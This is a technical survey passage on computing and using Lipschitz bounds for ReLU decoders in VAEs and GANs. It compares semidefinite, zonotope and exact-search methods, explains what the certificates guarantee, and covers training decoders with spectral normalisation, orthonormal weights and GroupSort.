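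Some valid inequalities link several ReLUs. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives all the quadratic ones and tests them on a small two-layer network. A standard set of constraints gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and the complete set lowered it to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among sampled pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is essentially exact for that network.

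### Faster semidefinite methods

LipSDP becomes expensive quickly. For a network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units, Xu and Sivaranjani put its cost at order $n^4 m^4$, so doubling the depth multiplies the work by 16. Their method, ECLipsE, replaces the large matrix condition with a chain of smaller ones. It starts from $M_0 = I$ and computes for each hidden layer

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14 \Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k.$$

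Each $M_k$ defines a way of measuring changes in layer $k$. If $\Delta h_k$ is the change in that layer's output, then

$$\Delta h_k^\top M_k\,\Delta h_k \;\le\; \Delta h_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}\,\Delta h_{k-1}.$$

A perturbation therefore never grows from one hidden layer to the next when we measure it this way. The last weight matrix converts the result back to Euclidean distance, which gives the bound

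$$L = \sqrt{\big\|W_K M_{K-1}^{-1} W_K^\top\big\|_2}.$$

Splitting the condition into a chain doesn't loosen the bound, but choosing the multipliers $\Lambda_k$ one layer at a time instead of all together does. ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_k$ with a small semidefinite program that also uses the next weight matrix. Its computational complexity is of order $n m^4$, which is linear in depth.

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs altogether. It uses one multiplier per layer, given by the formula

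$$\lambda_k = \frac{2}{\big\|W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top\big\|_2},$$

at a cost of order $n m^3$. The result never exceeds the product of the spectral norms. For the function $f$, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bound for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+c)$ |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 3.16 |
| Best rescaling | 3 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.35 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.08 |
| SeqLip, LipSDP-Neuron, ECLipsE | 2 |
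| True constant | 1 or 2, depending on the biases |

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on random networks of up to 100 layers. With 80 units per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. The two new methods, ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast, finished at every depth, with bounds very close to those of the LipSDP versions they approximate. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks, taking more than 30 minutes for 50 layers of 300 units. ECLipsE-Fast needed under 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units.

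A semidefinite method can also give a looser bound than the product. LipDiff replaces the usual solver with an eigenvalue optimisation that runs on graphics processors. In the same tests, its bounds for 50-layer networks were 10,000 to a million times the product.

Syed and Hu (2025) extend the closed-form approach to more choices of multipliers, with ECLipsE-Fast as a special case. Any multipliers that satisfy the LipSDP condition give a valid bound, so one can compute several of these bounds and keep the smallest.

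How much these methods gain depends heavily on the network. Kuang and colleagues point to an experiment in the original LipSDP paper where the product was too large by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. For their own MNIST classifier, described earlier, the differences were small:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | – |
| Best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
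| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

LipSDP is expected to take several times longer than ECLipsE. For some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimiser, rescaling reportedly gives nearly the same bound as the semidefinite methods. For a shallow decoder, it therefore makes sense to try rescaling and ECLipsE-Fast first.

Convolutional decoders are harder for the semidefinite methods. Xu and Sivaranjani suggest writing each convolution as a large dense matrix, but for a 64 × 64 feature map with 64 channels, even ECLipsE-Fast would have to invert a 262,144 × 262,144 matrix. Rescaling needs only the layers' norms and their gradients, which software can compute without writing out the dense matrices.

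None of these global methods uses the biases. Kuang and colleagues mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that combines a semidefinite program with a search to reduce some of the remaining looseness. The search takes exponential time, which limits the size of the networks the method can handle.

### Local bounds

A local bound can use the biases because they determine which units are on in the chosen region. In the running example, the input to the first hidden unit is $3z_1 - 4$. If the latent vector has length at most 1, this input is at most −1, so the unit is off. Only the second output can change in this region, with a slope of at most 2. The local Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, while the global constant is 3.

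For larger networks, the main task is to prove which units stay on or off throughout the region. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with intervals. It starts with a box in which each latent entry lies within a distance $r$ of a central value. If a layer's inputs have central values $c$ and radii $r$, its outputs before the ReLU have central values $Wc + b$ and radii $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A unit is on throughout the box if its interval is entirely positive, and off if the interval is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, the unit is undecided, and its entry in the Jacobian formula may be 0 or 1. Fast-Lip then passes intervals backward through this formula to bound the Jacobian's entries.

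Interval arithmetic is fast, but it ignores relations between units. Suppose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal $z$, which lies between 1 and 3, and a unit in the next layer receives $h_1 - h_2 - 1$. That input is always −1, so the unit is always off. Interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent and gives a range from −3 to 1, so it can't establish that the unit is off. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer.

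### Zonotopes

Jordan and Dimakis's method, ZLip, keeps track of such relations. It describes the possible values of a layer by a zonotope, which is a set of the form

$$\{\,c + Ey : -1 \le y_j \le 1 \text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

All units in the layer share the entries of $y$. In the example above, both hidden units equal $2 + y_1$, so their difference is exactly 0 and the next unit's input is exactly −1. Applying a weight matrix and bias to a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no approximation error.

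Undecided ReLUs do introduce an error. ZLip approximates each one by a straight line and adds a new variable to cover the difference. For an input $t$ between −1 and 1, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ always lies between $\tfrac12 t$ and $\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12$, so ZLip replaces it with

$$\tfrac12 t + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 y_{\text{new}}.$$

The more units are undecided, the more variables the zonotope needs and the longer the calculation takes.

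After this forward pass, ZLip runs a second pass backward through the network to bound the Jacobian. It measures latent changes by their largest entry (the maximum norm) and output changes by the sum of their absolute values (the sum norm). For these norms, the local Lipschitz constant is

$$\max_{z \text{ in the box}}\;\max_{-1 \le u_i \le 1}\;\|J(z)^\top u\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum norm. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, computes exactly this kind of product $J(z)^\top u$. ZLip starts with the set of all allowed vectors $u$ and carries a zonotope backward instead of a single vector. At an undecided unit it multiplies by a number between 0 and 1, and again adds a new variable to cover the uncertainty.

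The final zonotope contains every possible $J(z)^\top u$. Finding the largest sum norm of any vector in it is NP-hard, so ZLip solves a relaxation instead, which gives a proven upper bound in time proportional to the size of the zonotope's matrix $E$.

### Exact search

LipMIP, from Jordan and Dimakis's *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), computes the exact local constant. It writes the problem as a mixed-integer program with a zero-or-one variable for each undecided unit. A solver then searches the combinations, ruling out those that cannot contain the maximum. The search can take exponential time. The paper also describes LipLP, a faster version that lets these variables take fractional values and so gives only an upper bound.

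Jordan and Dimakis compared the methods on a classifier with two inputs and six hidden layers of 100 units. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, and the solver had 120 seconds per region. If it ran out of time, they recorded its best proven upper bound so far. The table lists averages over regions around 64 test points:

| Radius of the box | LipMIP, started from zonotopes | ZLip | Fast-Lip | CLEVER (an estimate, not a bound) |
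|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 369 | 422 | 9,940 | 361 |
| 0.1 | 455 | 617 | 12,900 | 439 |
| 0.25 | 891 | 1,550 | 20,000 | 465 |
| 1 | 6,490 | 5,810 | 31,000 | 904 |

For small boxes, ZLip's bound is close to the result of LipMIP's exact search, and Fast-Lip's is more than 20 times too large. As the box grows, more units become undecided and all the proven bounds get worse. At radius 1, ZLip's bound is below LipMIP's because the exact search often ran out of time. SeqLip's global estimate for this network, 2,720, is lower than all the proven local bounds at that radius.

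A global bound can also be smaller than a local one, even in a small region, if the network has many inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, the local method ZLip gave an average bound of 93,400 for boxes of radius 0.1, in about a second. The global method LipSDP gave 15,200 in more than four minutes. A decoder has far fewer inputs, which helps local methods because each latent entry widens the intervals. If both kinds of bound use the same norms, the smaller one is valid throughout the region.

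### Combining local information with LipSDP

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies the semidefinite approach to a Euclidean ball of latent vectors. Before processing each layer, the method bounds how fast the input to each unit can change. Multiplying that rate by the ball's radius bounds how far the input can move from its value at the centre. If the resulting range excludes zero, the ReLU's slope is known, and the method uses that slope instead of the general range from 0 to 1.

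In the running example with the unit ball around zero, the first unit's input is −4 at the centre and changes at a rate of at most 3, so it stays between −7 and −1 and the unit's slope is 0. The second unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its slope can be anything from 0 to 1. These slope ranges lower the bound to 2, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant.

As with ECLipsE, one version has closed-form multipliers. Its formula requires one end of each slope range to be zero, so it can use the information that a ReLU is off but not that one is on. It replaces a known slope of 1 with the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the bound valid but can make it larger. Xu and Sivaranjani report that the bounds from their local methods approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre for very small balls, which is the smallest value possible there.

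### Bounds for trained VAE and GAN decoders

Most tests of these methods use classifiers, which have few outputs. Jordan and Dimakis designed ZLip for decoders and tested it on VAEs and GANs trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used boxes of radius 0.05, centred on the encodings of test images for the VAEs and on random latent vectors for the GANs. The average bounds for the ReLU decoders trained on MNIST were:

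| Decoder | ZLip | Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 681 | 6,300 |
| Medium VAE | 2,390 | 1,060,000 |
| Large VAE | 6,560 | 57,100,000 |
| Convolutional VAE | 875 | 35,800 |
| Fully connected GAN | 15,500,000 | 295,000,000 |
| Convolutional GAN (DCGAN) | 434,000 | 22,400,000 |

ZLip took 0.5 to 4 seconds per region on these decoders and up to about 10 seconds on the CIFAR-10 versions, while Fast-Lip took milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, ZLip's bounds were tighter by factors ranging from about 3 for the small VAE to more than 2,000 for the large one.

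Most of ZLip's advantage on the large VAE comes from the forward pass, which determines whether units are on or off. For boxes of radius 0.1, Jordan and Dimakis replaced the zonotopes with intervals in one pass at a time. Using intervals only in the backward pass made the bound 27 times larger on average, while using them only in the forward pass made it about 1,360 times larger.

These numbers are not comparable with a product of spectral norms, because ZLip uses different norms. A bound of 681 means that if two latent vectors in the box differ by at most 0.01 in every entry, the absolute differences between their output pixels add up to at most 6.81. The small VAE has 20 latent entries and 784 output pixels, so switching to Euclidean distance can divide its Lipschitz constant by anything from 1 to $\sqrt{20 \times 784} \approx 125$. If 681 were the exact constant in ZLip's norms, the Euclidean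 constant over the same box could be anywhere from 5.4 to 681.

Jordan and Dimakis compared ZLip only with Fast-Lip on the decoders, because they knew of no other non-trivial method that could handle so many outputs. They did not report the largest slopes found by sampling, so the results show that ZLip is much tighter than Fast-Lip but not how close its bounds are to the true Lipschitz constants. The GANs' bounds may be large because the decoders are steep, the bounds are loose, or both.

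## What does the bound guarantee when the latent vector is perturbed?

Let $B$ be any Lipschitz bound for a decoder $g$, such as its product of spectral norms. For every latent vector $z$ and every latent perturbation $\delta$,

$$\|g(z+\delta) - g(z)\| \le B\,\|\delta\|.$$

The inequality holds however the perturbation arose. Even an attacker who knows every weight, has unlimited computing time and can use any method cannot move the output by more than $B\|\delta\|$. If $B$ is a local bound, $z$ and $z+\delta$ must both lie in its region.

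A certificate limits how bad the worst case can be, which testing cannot do. An attack shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attack achieved. Brau and colleagues describe how classifier defences have repeatedly withstood the known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakened them.

When an upper bound nearly matches the result of an attack, the worst case lies in the narrow range between them. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports both for a VAE decoder under latent perturbations. The upper bound, which came from a semidefinite program instead of a Lipschitz bound, closely matched the result of a gradient-based attack across a wide range of inputs.

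### The smallest move that could do damage

Dividing the inequality by $B$ gives its inverse. To move the output by a distance $D$, a perturbation needs a length of at least

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{D}{B}.$$

The smallest latent move that produces a given output change may be much larger than the bound implies, because $B$ is usually larger than the Lipschitz constant. In the running example, the product bound is 6 and the true constant is 3. The bound therefore implies that an output change of 0.6 requires a latent move of at least 0.1, but it actually requires at least 0.2.

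The bound also doesn't determine the direction in which the output moves. It only places $g(z+\delta)$ somewhere in a ball of radius $B\|\delta\|$ around $g(z)$. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same kind of ball for networks that label each pixel, and notes that it is pessimistic because the network cannot reach every point in it. A decoder with 20 latent entries and 784 output pixels reaches especially little of its ball, because its outputs form a surface of at most 20 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

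This pessimism matters when the bound determines how much noise to add. In *diffGHOST*, Guépin, Cisse and colleagues (2026) used the guarantee to protect the privacy of people in a dataset of recorded journeys. They trained a VAE that encodes each journey as four numbers and divided its latent space into boxes. If a box has a diagonal of length $d$, every point in it is within $d/2$ of the centre, so it decodes to a journey within $Bd/2$ of the one decoded from the centre. They added noise of radius $Bd/2$ to synthetic journeys from boxes where their generator had memorised training data, so a pessimistic $B$ makes the radius larger than necessary.

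At that radius the noisy journeys were chaotic. A radius four to eight times smaller kept more useful information, and the memorisation test no longer flagged the boxes. But the smaller radius is supported only by that test, not by a proof. Even at the original radius, the guarantee covers only the VAE's decoder, not the separate diffusion model that generated the journeys.

### Rounding errors

The proof treats the decoder as a function of real numbers, but computers round. Two latent vectors can be almost identical and still produce outputs that differ by a small fixed amount, so the program that runs on the computer is not strictly a Lipschitz function. If rounding moves any output in the region by at most $\rho$, the guarantee becomes

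$$\|\hat g(z+\delta) - \hat g(z)\| \le B\,\|\delta\| + 2\rho,$$

where $\hat g$ is the decoder as the computer runs it.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much rounding matters for classifiers by searching for false certificates from the verified program of Tobler and colleagues, which assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. He found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, and between about 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificates for the test images in 32-bit arithmetic.

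An attacker who supplies the weights can make rounding errors large enough that some certificates are false. Murray added one million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on biases. In 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found successful attacks on 24 of the certified images. A decoder from an untrusted source therefore needs its rounding errors checked as well as its spectral norms.

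### From distances to pixels

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, two images of 784 pixels are at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ apart, so the guarantee is vacuous once $B\|\delta\|$ reaches 28. Only images that differ by 1 at every pixel, such as an all-black and an all-white image, are that far apart. The limit can be lower for a given starting image. For example, no image is more than 14 away from a uniform mid-grey one. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values, the maximum distance is about 55. All these distances double if pixel values range from −1 to 1.

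A bound can be too loose to be useful without being vacuous. Turning $m$ pixels from black to white moves an image by $\sqrt{m}$, so a bound of 3 allows nine pixels to flip completely. Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold at a squared distance of 40.97, the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest one with a different label. This is a distance of 6.4, or about 41 flipped pixels. If $B\|\delta\|$ is above 6.4, the bound often cannot rule out one digit becoming another.

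The inverse formula gives the smallest latent moves that could cause three sizes of change:

| Lipschitz bound $B$ | Image change of 0.5 | Image change of 6.4 | Image change of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.128 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0064 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000064 | 0.000028 |

Jordan and Dimakis's bounds for trained decoders need a different conversion, because they limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For the medium-sized VAE trained on MNIST, ZLip's average bound was 2,390 over boxes of radius 0.05, so moving from the centre of the box to any point in it changes the pixels by at most $2{,}390 \times 0.05 = 119.5$ in total. Spread over 784 pixels, that is an average of 0.15 per pixel. The same calculation for all six ReLU decoders gives:

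| MNIST decoder | ZLip: average change allowed per pixel | Fast-Lip: average change allowed per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 0.043 | 0.40 |
| Medium VAE | 0.15 | 68 |
| Large VAE | 0.42 | 3,600 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.056 | 2.3 |
| Fully connected GAN | 990 | 19,000 |
| Convolutional GAN | 28 | 1,400 |

A pixel between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so Fast-Lip's bounds are vacuous for every decoder except the small VAE. ZLip's bounds are also vacuous for both GANs. The convolutional GAN ends in a tanh, so its pixels can change by up to 2, but its bounds are vacuous even with that larger range. The underlying bounds are averages over many boxes, and some boxes have larger values.

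An average change of 0.15 per pixel is large for an MNIST image, because most of the image is black. The mean pixel brightness is about 0.13, so the brightness of a typical digit adds up to about 102, and a total change of 119.5 is enough to erase the digit.

The small VAE does better, with a total of 34. No pixel changes by more than 1, so the sum of the squared changes is at most the sum of the absolute changes. The squared distance is therefore at most 34, below the threshold of 40.97.

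### The scale of the latent space

A Lipschitz bound is meaningful only relative to the scale of the latent space. Dividing every latent vector by ten and multiplying the first weight matrix by ten leaves every image unchanged, but in the running example it raises the product bound from 6 to 60. A perturbation of length 0.1 in the old units has length 0.01 in the new ones, so the bound on the output change is 0.6 in both cases.

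Comparing two decoders therefore requires a common unit of latent distance, such as the standard deviation of the prior. In that unit, a decoder with $B = 5$ and a prior standard deviation of 1 has the same guarantee as one with $B = 50$ and a prior standard deviation of 0.1.

For a VAE, we can also compare the size of a perturbation with the encoder's noise. If the encoder adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of 20 latent entries, the noise has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. A certificate for perturbations up to length 0.05 covers only a ninth of that distance. Training already makes the decoder robust on average to the longer random perturbations, so the certificate adds only a guarantee for the worst directions within its radius.

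The noise often differs between latent entries, and the bound can take this into account. Write the perturbation as $\delta = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,u$, so that $u$ measures each entry in units of its own noise. Then

$$\|g(z+\delta) - g(z)\| \le \|W_K\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\|_2\,\|u\|.$$

In the running example with $\sigma = (0.1, 0.5)$, the first matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.3, 0.5)$, so a perturbation with $\|u\| = 1$ moves the output by at most $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The ordinary bound gives a limit of 3 because it multiplies the perturbation's maximum length, 0.5, by 6.

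One can also use the prior to choose how large a region a local bound must cover. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, note that a VAE's prior has light tails, so one can approximately truncate the latent space. Under a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian prior, fewer than one draw in 10,000 has a norm above 13, so a bound for the ball of radius 13 covers almost all normal use.

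An attacker could still send a vector longer than 13, but the receiver can shrink any such vector to length 13 before decoding it. Moving two points to their nearest points in a ball never increases the distance between them, so the local bound then applies to every vector sent.

### A classifier that reads the image

Often another network, such as a classifier, processes the decoder's output. A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. If the function $F$ that computes the scores has Lipschitz bound $C$, then by the chain rule for Lipschitz constants, a latent perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of scores by at most $CB\|\delta\|$.

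Let $M$ be the margin, the winning score minus the second-highest. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance that the score vector moves, since one score can fall while the other rises. The classifier's decision therefore stays the same for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,C\,B}.$$

Brau and colleagues give the version for perturbations of the image, which lacks the factor $B$. With a margin of 1.5, $C = 2$ and $B = 5$, the certified radius is about 0.53 in image space and 0.106 in latent space. If the classifier applies a softmax to its scores, the probability vector moves at most half as far as the scores do, because the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues.

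Tobler and colleagues use a tighter formula that replaces $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm of the classifier's last weight matrix with the length of the difference between the two classes' rows. If those rows are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, their difference is $(0, 2)$, which has length 2, while the cruder formula gives $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{18} = 6$. The row formula triples the certified radius in this example because a change in the first feature shifts both scores equally.

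The radius depends on the margin relative to the constant, so neither number determines it alone. Doubling all the scores doubles both and leaves the radius unchanged. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) finds that a classifier with a large constant can still have good certified robustness if it separates the classes well. A large margin offers little protection when the scores change quickly. Brau and colleagues show a photograph on which an ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 but changes its decision after a perturbation of only about 0.07. A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

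These certificates guarantee that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. If the decoder outputs an image of a 7 and the classifier confidently labels it a 1, the certificate guarantees that the label stays 1 for all perturbations within the certified radius.

Some researchers use decoders to test classifiers against changes that are hard to describe mathematically, such as a new pose or a pair of glasses. They check that the classifier's decision stays the same over a set of latent vectors. Hanspal and Lomuscio list several problems with this method. The set may include latent vectors that decode to something other than the intended change, and it may omit some versions of that change. The decoder may also be unable to generate the change. If it never generates glasses, researchers can wrongly conclude that glasses do not affect the classifier. Analysing the decoder together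 with the classifier also takes a lot of computation.

Another option is a provable bound on the probability that a latent vector drawn from a stated distribution produces an acceptable output, which *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) considers. Such a bound is useful against random noise, but less so against an attacker, who can search for the rare latent vectors that fail.

### What does not follow

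A large bound is not evidence that a decoder is sensitive. Jordan and Dimakis compared methods on a digit classifier with six hidden layers. Over boxes of radius 0.1, ZLip's bound averaged 17.7 million and Fast-Lip's 145 million, while CLEVER's estimate from samples was 10.6. They warn that CLEVER is unreliable for networks with many inputs, so the true constant is unknown. Proving that a decoder is sensitive requires an actual pair of inputs. For example, if two latent vectors 0.01 apart decode to images 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

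Euclidean distance measures how much the pixel values change, which is only loosely related to what people see. A small change can alter the meaning of an image. In a picture of the number 1.5, the decimal point may be a single pixel, and deleting it changes the image by a distance of at most 1 but turns the number into 15. A harmless change can be much larger. Shifting a white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of 6.3. That is almost the median distance between a digit and the nearest one with a different label.

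The guarantee also offers almost no protection against an attacker who replaces the whole latent vector. Two typical vectors from a standard Gaussian prior with 100 entries are about 14 apart, so a bound of 2 or more allows a change of 28, the largest possible in a 784-pixel image. Shrinking overlong vectors does not help, because the replacement can have a normal length. Preventing the attack requires authentication, which lets the receiver detect a replaced vector.

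Processing after the decoder can break the guarantee. If a program sets every pixel above 0.5 to white (1) and every other pixel to black (0), a pixel that rises from 0.499 to 0.501 changes by 1 instead of 0.002. Classifiers have the same problem. Brau and colleagues note that the chosen class changes abruptly at a decision boundary, so no classifier is Lipschitz unless it always gives the same answer. They therefore base their certificates on the classifier's scores.

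A weaker guarantee still holds after thresholding. A pixel flips only if its value moves as far as the threshold, so if every pixel starts at least 0.2 away, flipping $m$ pixels requires an output change of at least $0.2\sqrt{m}$. An output change of 0.5 can therefore flip at most six pixels. Rounding pixels to the usual 256 levels weakens the guarantee much less. It changes the difference between two images by at most 1/255 per pixel, which adds at most 0.11 to the distance for 784 pixels.

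Random sampling after the decoder can break the bound. A VAE's decoder can output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which a program then draws the image. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, two 784-pixel images drawn independently from the same latent vector are typically about 4 apart, although $\delta = 0$. The bound still applies to the means, and to the images if the program adds the same noise to both, because the noise cancels in their difference.

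A decoder can have a small Lipschitz bound and still be a poor generator. For example, a decoder that outputs the same grey blur for every latent vector has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it can generate only one image. No latent attack can change that image, so a classifier applied to it keeps its decision at every latent radius, provided one class scores strictly highest.

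## How is a decoder trained to have a small bound, and what does it lose?

Training can keep a decoder's product bound small either by holding every layer's spectral norm at or below a chosen value or by adding the product to the loss that training minimises. Both methods limit the functions the decoder can represent, and they restrict ReLU decoders more than most others.

Each layer's spectral norm is usually limited to 1, which gives the whole decoder a bound of 1. The bound can still be set to $K$ by multiplying the decoder's output by $K$.

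### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm:

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\|W\|_2}.$$

The network computes with $\bar W$, while the optimiser updates $W$. An exact spectral norm at every update would be slow, so the method stores a vector $u$ for each layer and runs one round of power iteration per training step:

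1. Compute $W^\top u$, divide it by its length and call the result $v$.
2. Compute $Wv$, divide it by its length and call the result $u$.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as $u^\top W v$ and divide $W$ by it.
4. Compute the loss with the divided matrix and update $W$ by gradient descent.

The weights change little from one step to the next, so the old $u$ is a good starting point and one round is enough.

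Miyato and colleagues normalised only the discriminator, to stabilise GAN training. Lin, describing work presented at NeurIPS in 2021, explains that the method stops gradients from exploding, because no layer can magnify them, and from vanishing, because it keeps the weights at a sensible size.

Later GANs applied spectral normalisation to the generator too, but that alone does not give the generator a product bound of 1. The generators of Miyato and colleagues contained batch normalisation, whose factors can have any size. Their method also relies on the flattened-kernel shortcut described earlier, so a convolution's true norm can exceed 1. Finally, the power iteration's estimates lag behind the weights as they change. In a discriminator with seven convolutional layers, the normalised norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, but ten layers with norm 1.05 would have a product of 1.63. A certificate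 therefore requires recomputing the norms after training.

### Projection

Spectral normalisation shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, which can leave the decoder's Lipschitz constant smaller than the bound allows. In the running example, $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ become $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1/3)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1/2, 1)$. The product of the spectral norms is now 1, but the true Lipschitz constant is only 1/2.

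Projection replaces each matrix, after an ordinary training step, with the nearest one whose spectral norm is at most 1. If we measure nearness by the sum of squared differences between entries, this lowers every singular value above 1 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the running example, both matrices become the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant and the product of the norms are both 1.

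For bounds in the maximum norm, the projection acts on each row separately. It reduces the absolute values in the row by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to 1. For example, the row $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ becomes $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$.

### Orthonormal layers

A stricter constraint sets every singular value of a layer's weight matrix to 1. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, as most decoder layers do, the matrix then has orthonormal columns and preserves the length of every vector. Misalignment between neighbouring layers no longer causes any loss, because each matrix stretches all directions equally.

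Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, enforce this with an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Its simplest version repeats

$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac12 (I - W^\top W)\big),$$

which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\tfrac32\sigma - \tfrac12\sigma^3$. A singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps, and a value of 1 stays put. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm beforehand ensures that the iteration converges if no singular value is zero.

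The iteration uses only multiplication and addition, so gradients can pass through it and the optimiser can work on unconstrained weights. About 15 repetitions are typically enough, but each one multiplies large matrices, so Anil and colleagues ran two or three during training and 15 or more at the end. The finished network stores the orthonormal matrices, so it runs at normal speed.

Some alternatives are orthogonal by construction. Luo and colleagues describe the Cayley transform, which starts from a square matrix $B$ with $B^\top = -B$ and computes

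$$\big(I + \tfrac12 B\big)\big(I - \tfrac12 B\big)^{-1}.$$

The result is exactly orthogonal for every such $B$, although the formula cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue.

### Why ReLUs suit these constraints poorly

The absolute value function is a sum of two ReLUs:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The ReLU network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but each of its two weight matrices has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Rescaling the hidden units cannot lower this product. Halving the output weights lowers it to 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$.

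Adding layers does not remove the obstacle. Anil and colleagues prove that if every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and the single output has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, a ReLU network can only be linear (up to an added constant). The proof works backwards from the output. Let $w_i$ be the last layer's weights, whose squares sum to at most 1, and $d_i$ the slopes of the last hidden units. For the gradient to have length 1, we need

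$$\sum_i d_i^2\,w_i^2 = 1,$$

which is possible only if $d_i = 1$ for every unit with a nonzero weight. Those units are on almost everywhere, so the last hidden layer acts as a linear map and merges with the output layer. Repeating the argument collapses the whole network into a single layer. The function $|x|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, so no ReLU network whose product is 1 can represent it.

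A similar argument applies to decoders with many outputs. Suppose that every layer has norm at most 1 and that the decoder preserves the length of every small latent perturbation throughout some region. If a first-layer unit with nonzero weights is off, the layer shortens perturbations in the direction of those weights, and later layers cannot restore the lost length. All such units must therefore be on throughout the region. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the decoder is affine there. A ReLU decoder with this norm constraint can therefore be nonlinear in a region only by shortening some small latent perturbations there.

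Anil and colleagues saw this trade-off in digit classifiers trained with orthonormal weights, scaled so that the bound was 10. The ReLU network's steepest slopes on the training data were closer to 8. Tighter limits also kept more units on. In the worst case, about 10% were on for all the training data and so added no nonlinearity.

### Activations that preserve length

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it turns the inputs $(3, 5)$ into $(5, 3)$. Sorting only rearranges the entries of a vector, so it doesn't change the length of a small perturbation.

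A MaxMin network can represent $|x|$ with a spectral norm product of 1. The first layer computes $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, sorting turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1.

To compare constraints and activations, Anil and colleagues estimated the Wasserstein distance between real images and images from a GAN. This distance is the largest gap between the average outputs on the two sets that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce, so a higher estimate means that the network makes better use of its allowance. On MNIST, networks with three layers gave these estimates:

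| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Björck iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |
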